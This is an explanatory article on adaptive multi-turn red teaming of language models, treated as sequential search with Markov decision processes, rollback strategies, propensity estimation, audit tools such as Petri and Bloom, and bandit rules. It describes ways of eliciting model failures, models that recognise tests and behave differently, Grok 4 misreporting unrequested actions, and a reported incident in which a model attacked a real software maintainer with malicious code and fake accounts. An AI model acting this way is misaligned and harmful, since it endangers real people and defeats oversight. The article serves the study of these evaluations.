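# Adaptive multi-turn red teaming as a sequential search problem

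## Testing a model through conversation: the setting and the formal problem

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it behave unsafely or in other ways its developers do not want. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. A developer might use red teaming to learn whether a chatbot will give out dangerous instructions or encourage a user who is losing touch with reality. A single question can trigger some undesired behaviours, but others appear only after several exchanges, because a language model's reply depends on everything that came before it in the conversation. Testers have to hold a conversation to find these.

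The *target* is the model or system under test. The *tester*, a person or a program, writes the user's side of the conversation. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply shows the behaviour the tester is looking for. A *run* is one complete conversation, and its *history* is the messages and replies so far. A run in which the judge finds the behaviour is a *failure* of the target, which is the result the tester hopes for. Because messages take time and money, a test has a *query budget*, the number of messages the tester may send to the target across all runs.

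A tester is adaptive if it uses the target's replies to choose its next message. With a limited budget, adaptive red teaming is a search in which the tester uses each message both to try to cause a failure and to change or learn something about where one might occur.

### From prompt lists to testers that converse

Early red teaming of language models relied largely on people, who are inventive but slow and expensive. The cheaper alternative was a fixed list of prompts that developers could send unchanged to each new model. Fixed lists make models easy to compare, but they become less effective at finding failures over time. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a February 2024 test of whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. Models released within a year of the test scored nearly perfectly on it, but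 testers that adapted to these newer models still elicited the mistake with prompts that were not on the list.

Lists of single messages also miss failures that only emerge in conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, human testers who conversed with the target had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. ASR is the share of test goals on which the tester obtained a failure, under a stated budget and judge. Reported ASRs for the same defences were in the single digits against automated single-message attacks. The two sets of attacks differed in who ran them as well as in the number of turns, so the gap can't be attributed to conversation alone.

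AI models can now conduct these test conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the tester and another the judge, and it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains the tool. According to its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the tester takes a short description of a scenario, invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and conducts the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained specifically as a tester because its existing approaches did not scale.

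Older methods are still in use. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways past the safeguards of leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes tests that used fixed single messages in seven languages, simulated users who follow a persona and tactics that experts wrote, and about 4,100 sessions with an automated investigator.

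Single-message tests and simulated conversations can give substantially different results. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) responded harmlessly to 99.3% of risky single messages, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations, give or take 14 points. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as a failure. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site, the 60% rose to 94%, so a tester has to specify whether the target is the bare model or the model with its surrounding system.

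### The conversation as a decision process

Given the history *h*, the tester chooses a message *u*. The target returns a reply *a*, which is random because language models normally draw their words from a probability distribution. The message and reply join the history to make a new one, *h′*, and the judge gives it a score *r*(*h′*). The tester then chooses the next message.

This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence when outcomes are partly random. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. It is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) applies this model to Petri-style audits: the state is the history, the action is the tester's next message, the transition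 is the target's random reply, and the reward is the judge's score between 0 and 1. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) proposed much the same formulation a year earlier.

A conversation has the Markov property almost automatically when the state is its full history, because the history records how that state was reached. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. Belaire and colleagues write the probability of a whole reply as the product of these probabilities. An earlier exchange can therefore influence the reply only by being in the text. The property fails if something outside the text carries over, for instance if the target keeps a memory between conversations or the operator restricts an account after suspicious requests. Including those things in the state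 restores the property. The state should also include the remaining query budget, because an attacker with the same history may do better to be patient with ten messages left and to make a direct attempt with one.

What the tester needs to know about a history is its value, meaning how much reward it can expect from there on. Jao and Lampinen use two versions, both of which are textbook Bellman equations:

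*V*(*h*) = *r*(*h*) + γ · E[*V*(*h′*)]

*V\**(*h*) = *r*(*h*) + γ · max over *u* of E[*V\**(*h′*)]

E is the average over what may happen next. In the upper equation, the tester chooses messages in its usual way, and the average covers both its messages and the target's replies. In the lower one, it picks the best message each time, so the average covers only the replies. The discount γ, 0.9 in their experiments, makes later rewards count for less: a score of 1 three turns ahead is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, now. Each value depends on the values one step later, so the harmless-looking messages that led to a failure also get credit for it.

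The choice of reward can change which conversation a search prefers. With a discount factor of 0.9, three replies in a row that each score 0.5 have a discounted sum of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355, while one reply that scores 1, with nothing after it, has a sum of 1. But Jao and Lampinen report an audit's outcome as its highest single score, and by that measure the single reply is twice as good. The discounted sum is a convenient guide for their search, but it doesn't quite match the outcome they report. A tester who wants one clear failure can instead give a reward of 1 at the first failure, stop there, and not discount. The value of a history is then the probability of obtaining a failure with the messages that remain.

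An action can also be a *strategy*, a general plan for the run, rather than a single message. The number of possible messages is practically endless, so many testers first pick a strategy and leave the wording to a language model. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plan and the wording in separate modules to distinguish the effect of a better plan from that of better wording. The tester that Huang and colleagues trained states a strategy and then writes a message to fit it. Belaire and colleagues train the two levels separately, by hierarchical reinforcement learning. A short list of strategies is far easier to search than all possible messages, but a strategy's result then depends on how well the language model carries it out.

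Then there is the question of what to do with a reply once the judge has scored it. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues a controller reads the history and the score and decides whether to

- continue to the next message,
- retry the current message in a revised form,
- go back to an earlier point in the conversation,
- restart from an empty history, or
- stop.

These decisions determine where the budget goes. Petri's tester has similar options. Anthropic lists tools for sending a message, rolling the conversation back, ending it, and altering the target's surroundings in several ways. Jao and Lampinen keep such moves out of the decision process itself. Their process defines a tree of possible conversations, and a search procedure goes back as it explores the tree. Either formulation works, but if going back counts as an action, the state must also record the earlier histories to which the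 tester could return.

### What the tester cannot see

All this assumes known probabilities for the target's replies, but the tester does not have them. After a polite refusal, it has to guess whether the target would keep refusing whatever it sent or comply after one more message.

A formal model can include that ignorance by treating the target's disposition, its present readiness to show the behaviour, as a hidden part of the state. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The tester's observations are the target's replies, which depend on the disposition but don't fully reveal it. The tester keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible disposition, and revises it after every reply. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) uses this form for attacks on automated security systems, where the attacker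 never sees the whole system. *TSR* (2026) uses it more generally, for AI agents that act over many turns in games or on the web.

The two descriptions are compatible. Someone who knew the target's exact reply probabilities would need only the history. For everyone else, the history is evidence about something that underlies it. The target's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing the text, illustrate this. They follow from the history and the network's weights, so a perfect predictor of the target would learn nothing new from them. But no tester is close to a perfect predictor, so Jao and Lampinen can still use activations to make useful forecasts of later judge scores. Reading activations requires access to the inside of the model, which a tester using an ordinary chat window does not have.

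A target's suspicion that it is being tested is a hidden disposition of some practical importance, and a tester who reads only the replies may not notice it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, investigators with tools for reading the network's internals linked such a suspicion to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

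### Multi-turn, multi-step and repeated sampling

A tester can spend ten messages on a target in quite different ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

| | What the target reads | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | The new message and every earlier exchange in the run | The next message, in light of the replies |
| Multi-step | The new message alone | The wording, rewritten in light of earlier replies |
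| Repeated sampling | The same message alone, each time | Nothing |

In a multi-turn test, the context carries over from one message to the next. In a multi-step test, the tester learns from each attempt but the target starts afresh, so ten rounds of rewriting amount to ten separate one-message conversations. Repeated sampling resends the same message and relies on chance alone. A message that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. Researchers call this measure *best-of-k success*, which counts a goal as achieved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A method that rewrites its prompt twenty times also benefits from twenty draws, and evaluators have to subtract that benefit before crediting the rewriting.

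Carried-over context can help or hinder the tester. Belaire and colleagues argue that tests made of separate rounds often inflate the attacker's success, because the target lacks the context it would need to recognize what the attacker is doing. *MultiBreak* (2026), however, finds that conversations expose more failures than single adversarial prompts aimed at the same harmful goals, with one attempt each, and that messages that look harmless alone become effective in context. Some of that context may be unnecessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed successful conversations without their openings and found that, on average, about half of the tester's messages were enough to recover the same progress, though the tester may have needed the earlier messages to find the later ones.

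Real testers mix all three kinds of move. A program may converse for four turns, go back one turn, reword its last message and send the new version twice. Each message to the target counts as one against the budget, whichever kind of move it belongs to.

### Who can rewind

A tester can rewind a conversation when it controls what the target reads. Programs usually reach a language model through an interface that keeps no record of the conversation, so the caller sends the full history with every request. To go back two turns, the tester sends the history without its last two exchanges, which leaves the target no trace of the abandoned branch. Rollback is on by default in Petri, where Meridian Labs sets a limit of 30 turns. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.1, the investigator could rewind or restart at will, and one investigation might contain dozens of conversations from the target's point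 of view.

Someone using a finished product has much less freedom, and so does a tester who works on the live product. Some chat services let a user rewind slightly by editing an earlier message. But a user cannot take back an e-mail that an AI agent has already sent, or erase a refused request from the operator's logs. If the service keeps the conversation as it happened, a clumsy question stays in the history and may make the target more likely to refuse requests for the rest of the run.

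A failure that the tester reached by rewinding is still a real failure, because without the abandoned branches it is one ordinary conversation, which a user could in principle have had by luck. But rewinding distorts the frequency of failures. It shows that the target can be brought to the behaviour but gives little evidence of its *propensity*, how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. The investigator can also write words into the target's own earlier turns, including, in some of Anthropic's sessions, the target's private reasoning, which commercial users cannot do. A failure that depends on this may not correspond to any conversation a member of the public could have.

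### An example with four messages

Suppose a tester can send four messages and wants to elicit one failure from the target model. Asking a question directly in a new conversation elicits a failure 10% of the time. The tester can instead send a preparatory message first, which never elicits a failure itself but makes the target receptive half the time. The question then elicits a failure 40% of the time if the target is receptive and 5% of the time if it is not.

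If the tester asks a direct question in each of four fresh conversations, all four miss with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the tester finds a failure 34% of the time. The other simple plan is to prepare and then ask, and to do this twice. Each run finds a failure with probability 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. Both runs miss with probability 0.775² = 0.601, so the tester finds a failure 40% of the time.

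Now suppose the tester can see whether the target has become receptive, and can rewind or reset the conversation without using a message. If the preparation works, the tester asks the question, and if the target does not fail, the tester rewinds to just before the question and asks again. With *n* messages left, the probability of getting a failure from a receptive target is therefore 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.40, 0.64 and 0.784 for one, two and three messages. If the preparation does not work, the tester resets and starts again with one message fewer.

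Call the best achievable chance from a fresh conversation *F*(*n*). With one message left there is nothing to do but ask, so *F*(1) = 0.10. For larger *n* the tester compares two options:

- ask now: 0.10 + 0.90 × *F*(*n* − 1)
- prepare: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.5 × *F*(*n* − 1)

| Messages left | Ask now | Prepare | Best, *F*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
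| 3 | 0.325 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

The answer for four messages is 0.6145. It comes from the lower Bellman equation, with no discount and with the remaining budget as part of the state.

In the example, seeing the target's state and rewinding the conversation are separate advantages. A tester who can see whether the target is receptive but cannot rewind succeeds 45% of the time, assuming a missed question ruins the conversation, as it might for a user of a finished product. A tester who can rewind but cannot see the target's state does best by preparing once and asking three times from the same point, which works 0.5 × 0.784 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.95³) = 46% of the time. The fixed plan works 40% of the time, so either advantage alone adds five or six percentage points. Together they add 21, because returning to a good position helps much more when the tester can recognise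 one.

In the version with the hidden state, the tester also updates its belief about the target. After the preparation, it puts the probability that the target is receptive at 50%. If a question then fails, that probability falls to 0.30 / 0.775, or 39%. The next question from the same point has about an 18.5% chance of working, still better than the 10% chance for a direct question in a new conversation, so the tester continues from that point.

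A tester that looks only one step ahead never prepares, however large its budget. It picks the message more likely to produce a failure immediately, and that is always the question, with a 10% chance against zero for the preparation. After a miss the chances are the same, so it asks again. With four messages, its chance of finding a failure is 34%, even if it has every power to see and rewind. Looking two steps ahead is enough to fix this here, as the second row of the table shows. In a real conversation, the useful preparation may take more than one message, and the tester has to estimate the four probabilities from the same replies, and within the same budget, that it uses to look for a failure.

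## What the test is for: finding a failure, mapping failures, estimating a rate or reaching a verdict

The tester in the four-message example wanted to find one failure of any kind. A developer may instead want a list of a model's weaknesses, an estimate of how often it fails, or a decision on whether to release it. These aims require different messages, and a search that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

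### Four aims and one next message

The aims differ in what the tester tries to achieve with its query budget:

- To *find a failure*, the tester maximises the probability that at least one run fails.
- To *map failures*, it maximises the number of different failure types it finds, or its *coverage*, the share of a defined space of failure types, strategies or situations that the test has reached.
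- To *estimate a rate*, it first fixes a population of conversations, such as those that customers held last month. The rate is the probability that a conversation drawn from that population is a failure, and the tester tries to estimate it with as little error as possible.
- To *reach a verdict*, it states a hypothesis, such as "this model fails at most 10% of the time", and a rule for rejecting it. Rejecting a true hypothesis is a *Type I error*, and the rule has to keep the probability of one below a limit that the tester sets before starting, often 5%.

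Suppose a pharmacy chain is testing its chatbot with single questions. A failure is a false statement that a customer might act on.

| Topic | Share of customers' questions | Failures in the test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 90% | 2 of 40 |
| Drug interactions | 8% | 8 of 20, all the same mistake |
| Emergencies | 1% | 2 of 20 |
| Medicines for pets | 1% | Not tested |

A tester who wants one more failure should ask about drug interactions, where the chance of finding one is about 40%. That question adds little to a map of failures, because the map already includes that mistake. A tester who is building a map should ask about pets, where any failure would be new.

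A question about orders is the most useful one for estimating the overall failure rate. The estimated failure rate for orders, based on forty questions, is 5%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Since orders make up 90% of use, they add about 3.1 points of uncertainty to the overall rate. Drug interactions add 0.9 points and emergencies less than 0.1. The failure rate for pets cannot change the overall rate by more than one point.

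For the verdict, suppose the chain will not release a chatbot that fails on more than 10% of emergency questions. Only emergency questions bear on that. The tester might decide to ask 40 fresh ones and reject the chatbot if it fails on eight or more. This rule rejects a chatbot exactly at the limit 4.2% of the time, so it meets the 5% standard. It also passes a chatbot with a 20% failure rate 44% of the time, so a low Type I error doesn't make a test sensitive. (If the chain's limit applied to the overall rate, the verdict and the estimate would draw on the same questions.)

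The example also shows why an estimate needs known sampling probabilities. The chatbot has failed on 12 of 80 test questions, or 15%, but its failure rate with customers is closer to 8%, because the tester asked about drug interactions far more often than customers do. The tester can correct for this by weighting each topic's failure rate by its known share of customer questions: 0.90 × 5% + 0.08 × 40% + 0.01 × 10% = 7.8%, plus at most one point for pets. A tester that improvises each message from the last reply can record which conversations failed, but it normally has no figures for how likely it was to choose them or how likely a user would be to have them.

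### What a target can be led to do and what it tends to do

Finding a failure takes only one conversation that works, while a target's propensity depends on all the conversations that users hold. Let *f*(*c*) be the probability that the target fails when the user's side of the conversation is *c*, and *P*(*c*) the probability that a user conducts it that way. Then

elicitation looks for: max over *c* of *f*(*c*)

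propensity is: Σ *P*(*c*) · *f*(*c*), summed over all *c*

A search for the conversation most likely to produce a failure picks one that does so 90% of the time over one that does so 1% of the time, even if the second adds far more to the propensity. If one user in 100 million holds the first conversation and one in ten holds the second, the first adds 0.000000009 to the propensity and the second adds 0.001, about 100,000 times as much.

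In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024) write the risk from a model as a longer version of the same sum. It runs over types of user, the conversations each type has and the outputs that follow, and weights each output by its harm. They think nobody can compute it in practice, because the space of conversations is vast and representative data on users are hard to get. Scale Labs uses "propensity" somewhat differently, to mean what a model would do if it had a dangerous capability. Its PropensityBench gives models simulated dangerous capabilities and tests whether they use them, so it also doesn't measure ordinary use.

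Suppose a tester can reach a failure only through a conversation no ordinary user would hold, such as forty turns of disconnected fragments. The conversation still shows that the failure can happen. An attacker need not behave like an ordinary user, and once someone publishes the conversation anyone can paste it in, so *P*(*c*) can change overnight. But it provides almost no evidence about the present failure rate. Whether the failure belongs on a map or counts towards a verdict depends on whether the tester included such conversations when defining the space to map or the rule for the verdict.

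It is hard to know that no user would ever hold such a conversation. If a system has 100 million conversations a day, something that happens once in ten million conversations happens ten times a day. Users also do things that testers find contrived, and so do the programs that now send messages to AI agents. In 2026, Anthropic described failures of simulated agents as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents, and said developers should measure and study them before giving agents more authority. That also seems right for failures found through odd conversations. The tester can report that the target can be led to fail in this way, and then look for a more ordinary conversation that produces the same failure.

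### Searching for likely paths to failure

*Adaptive stress testing* builds that preference for ordinary routes into the search. Engineers have used it on self-driving cars and robots, where they learn little from a simulated crash that requires a string of freak events. The tester receives a large reward for reaching a failure, a smaller one for coming close, and at every other step the logarithm of that step's probability. These logarithms are more negative for less likely steps, and they add up to the log-probability of the whole path. Three steps with a probability of 0.1 each lower the reward by 6.9 in total, while a single step with a probability of 0.0001 lowers it by 9.2, so the tester prefers the longer but likelier path.

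Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, brought the method to language models. They trained a tester with this reward for each message:

reward = α · (harmfulness of the reply) + ζ · (harmfulness of message and reply together) + γ · (log-probability of the message ÷ its length)

A safety classifier supplies the two harmfulness scores. At each turn during training, the tester writes two candidate messages, the target answers both, and training shifts the tester towards the message that earned the higher reward. Starting from harmless Reddit conversations, the trained tester had an attack success rate 5.1 times that of earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and its messages were 2.1 times as likely. The weight γ sets the trade-off between harmfulness and likelihood. When the researchers rewarded harmfulness alone, the messages drifted towards text to which the target assigned low probability.

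The likelihood in this reward is the probability that the *target* would generate the message. For the models Hardy and colleagues tested, which had no training as assistants and simply continue a text, this is a fair estimate of how likely a person is to write the message. It is a worse estimate for a chatbot, because people don't write to chatbots the way chatbots reply.

Burden and colleagues score the user's side of a conversation without training anything. Their starting point is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they approximate it with a reference language model that stands in for an ordinary user. If *u*ᵢ is the user's *i*-th message and *h*ᵢ₋₁ the history before it, the *conversational complexity* is

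CC = −Σ log *p*(*u*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁)

A low complexity score means the user had to supply little that was unusual. Burden and colleagues compare three conversations that end in the same harmful answer: a long fictional set-up, a short coded string and a plain exchange of two user messages. The coded string is the shortest at 128 bits, compared with 504 for the plain exchange and 2,224 for the fictional set-up. But with LLaMA-2 as the reference model, the plain exchange has the lowest complexity, at 115, compared with 134 for the coded string and 352 for the fictional set-up. They worry most about the plain exchange because an ordinary user could stumble on it.

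One proposed measure for comparing targets is the minimum complexity over all conversations that lead to a given behaviour. A search can only give an upper bound on this minimum, which is the complexity of the simplest successful conversation found so far. A better search may find a simpler one.

The two measures score long, bland conversations differently. Complexity is a sum, so every extra message raises it, whereas ASTPrompter divides by length and hardly penalises ordinary padding. Neither is a propensity. With base-2 logarithms, a complexity of 115 means a probability of 2⁻¹¹⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10³⁴, but that is the probability of one exact wording, and countless other wordings would have worked as well. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, deal with this by searching over categories of user queries instead of exact prompts. They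 want categories general enough to turn up in real use and specific enough to trigger the failure reliably.

### Audits for undesired behaviour

Much red teaming starts from a list of harmful requests and checks whether the target complies. An audit can also look for behaviour that the user never asked for, such as lying about completed work or encouraging a delusion. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) treated this as a search problem. They trained language models, called investigator agents, to take a description of a behaviour and find prompts that make the target show it.

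Rare behaviour is hard to learn from. As Sarah Schwettmann of the non-profit lab Transluce explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the training reward is then sparse. If a prompt makes the target fail once in 150 replies, a tester that samples ten replies will probably see nothing, and it can't tell that prompt from a hopeless one. In June 2025 Transluce introduced the *propensity bound* to get around this. The tester draws replies from a second model, *q*, that shows the behaviour more readily, and checks how probable the target, *p*, finds them. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which uses the bound to train its own tester, gives the reward for a prompt *x* and a reply *y* as

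*R*(*x*, *y*) = λ · *S*(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

where *S* is the judge's score and λ its weight. By Jensen's inequality, the average of *R* over *q*'s replies cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(λ*S*) over the target's own replies. So a high average reward guarantees that the target itself sometimes scores high. Suppose every reply from *q* is a failure with *S* = 1, and the target's log-probability for these replies is on average 5 lower than *q*'s. Then the target fails on this prompt with a probability of at least e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150. The tester can now improve its prompts step by step, long before it has seen the target fail.

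Transluce's summary of the work, on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, describes testers that write realistic prompts for open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Despite its name, the bound describes the prompts the tester wrote. It doesn't measure how often users write such prompts, so it mainly helps a tester find failures.

Transluce's next large project, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), mapped failures across six open-weight models. It searched for single prompts that trigger odd or harmful behaviour, grouped the successful ones into more than 1,300 patterns, and then sampled many replies to estimate how often each pattern works. Some behaviours appear in 1% of replies and others nearly every time. A search that maximises a judge's score will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. In *WeirdChat*, an early version of the self-harm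 judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and people had to correct the judge's instructions over several rounds.

Petri searches whole conversations, each starting from a scenario description that Anthropic calls a seed instruction. Anthropic's *Petri* announcement reports that 111 seeds were enough to elicit deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse across 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two tester models ran each seed once, and three judge models scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target model on each dimension. One finding was a pattern in which Grok 4 took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

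Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another. Their absolute values depend on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to show the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Adding fifty seeds about whistleblowing would probably raise every model's average whistleblowing score, even though no model had changed. Petri is therefore suited to finding and mapping failures.

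Anthropic's companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A researcher describes the behaviour, a model invents many scenarios in which it might occur, a tester acts them out, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of runs that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and flattery of deluded users, with three sets of 100 runs for each model and behaviour. To check the tool, they gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten peculiar ways, and Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

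This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a difference between models. It is weaker evidence about the size of any rate in use, because an elicitation rate is measured over scenarios that one model invented and another acted out. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for rates in use. They describe Bloom's runs as natural and unsteered, in contrast to Petri's, yet the tester in each run tries to bring about the behaviour and stops when it succeeds. The results also depend heavily on which model is the tester. On one planted quirk, becoming increasingly peppy, the instructed model and the ordinary one differed by about six points on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 was the tester, but by only one when GPT-5 was.

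BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension of Bloom, searches for behaviour too rare for Bloom to find efficiently. The tester holds several conversations per scenario and revises its strategy based on earlier scores. The program also alters how the target picks its words. At each token, it computes the target's ordinary probabilities and the probabilities the same model would give if told to show the behaviour, then samples from a mixture that favours tokens plausible under both. It excludes any token whose ordinary probability falls below a floor. The method raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. For encouragement of self-harm by the model Qwen3.5-4B, the average score was 100% of the maximum, compared with 51% for Bloom with repeated attempts and the same computing power.

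The program pushed the target towards failure at every token, so the 100% is not a failure rate. The method produces examples that developers can study or use in training. The unmodified target assigns the individual tokens in these examples at least as much probability as those in Bloom's ordinary transcripts, so it could have written the replies itself. That doesn't establish how often it would write them. A tester could try to estimate this from the token probabilities with and without the program's push, using importance sampling, which reweights samples to undo a known bias in how they were drawn.

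### When the target recognises the test

All of these audits assume that the target behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In July 2026 an accident let researchers examine that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm. The model had stated, wrongly, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation.

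Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and used Petri to run eight models through them (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

What a target believes about its situation can bias these figures in either direction. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may misbehave more because it believes nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A target may misbehave less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but later Anthropic models did so much more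 often, so Järviniemi and colleagues decline to attribute the later models' lower rates of misbehaviour to better alignment. A target's written reasoning also doesn't reveal everything it can recognise. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, though the question itself may have prompted the idea.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding failures in which the target said the situation was fake. The incident strongly supports this advice, since Mythos 5 said the same thing when the people were real, and attacked them. The researchers also replayed the incident in simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked directly, the model now usually said that an attack would harm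 a real person, but when left to continue its task, it attacked in every run they observed. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when they added a section to the notes explicitly telling it not to. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore can't be the whole explanation, and asking a target what it would do is less reliable than observing what it does.

A target that recognises the test undermines all four aims. A search for one failure can miss a weakness that appears only in real use, or find one that appears only because the target treats the situation as fake. A map may have blank areas because the scenarios there look artificial rather than because the target is sound. An estimate becomes biased, and more runs increase the tester's confidence in it without removing the bias. A verdict can meet its error limit and still be wrong about the model in use. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot would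 fail on 20% of real emergency questions, but recognises half of the test questions as a test and answers those correctly. It would then fail on 10% of the test questions and pass the chain's rule 96% of the time, instead of the 44% expected at its real failure rate.

UK AISI applies this caution to its own favourable results. It found that recent models refused to help with safety research less often than earlier ones, but it does not conclude that they would never undermine such research, because it cannot rule out that they behaved differently in the test than they would outside it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage in an earlier Petri-based test and noted the same limitation.

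A more realistic test is the obvious way to make targets less likely to recognise that they are being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible tester messages back for revision before the target sees them. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which targets said they were in a test by a median of 47%. Anthropic has no firm evidence on how often targets recognised a test without saying so. The changes also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, and some targets missed them. As a result, several models took fewer unrequested actions, which looks like an improvement in the scores but may only mean that the models didn't notice the opportunities.

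## Bandit methods: choosing which strategy to try next

A tester often starts with a list of strategies and no idea which works on the target. Trying each one the same number of times wastes much of the budget on weak ones, but settling on the first that works may miss a much better one. Statisticians call this the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and has to decide which to play next.

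### Strategies as slot machines

Each strategy is an *arm*, and each use of it is a *pull*. A pull succeeds, with a reward of 1, if the judge finds the behaviour; otherwise the reward is 0. In the basic version of the problem, arm *i* has a fixed but unknown probability μᵢ of success, and the pulls are independent. The tester learns nothing about the arms it didn't pull.

*Regret* measures what this ignorance costs. Let μ\* be the success probability of the best arm, Δᵢ = μ\* − μᵢ the amount by which arm *i* falls short of it, and *T*ᵢ(*n*) the number of times the tester has pulled arm *i* after *n* pulls. Then

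regret = *n* · μ\* − E[number of successes] = Σ Δᵢ · E[*T*ᵢ(*n*)]

Suppose one strategy works 40% of the time and another 20%. A tester who alternates between them for 1,000 pulls can expect 300 successes, compared with 400 from always using the better strategy, so the regret is 100. With continued alternation, regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls, but a good rule for choosing strategies makes it grow much more slowly.

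### Three rules for the next pull

Suppose a tester has made 20 pulls on three strategies, with these results:

| Strategy | Successes | Success rate | UCB bonus | UCB score | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 70% |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.29 | 25% |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 5% |

The *epsilon-greedy* rule picks an arm at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best record. If A has the best record and ε = 0.1, the rule chooses A about 93% of the time and B and C about 3% each. The random picks ignore the arms' records, so C gets as many of them as B even if B has done better.

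The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's success rate and pulls the arm with the highest total:

score = success rate + *c* · √(ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of pulls so far, *n*ᵢ is the number on arm *i*, and *c*, set to √2 in the table, controls how much the rule explores. UCB picks B next, although A has twice its success rate, because B has had only five pulls, which leaves more room for its true success rate to be higher than the observed one. If B then fails, its score falls to 1.174 while A's rises to 1.180, so UCB picks A for the following pull. An arm's bonus shrinks as the tester uses it and slowly grows while the tester uses others, so UCB eventually returns to every arm.

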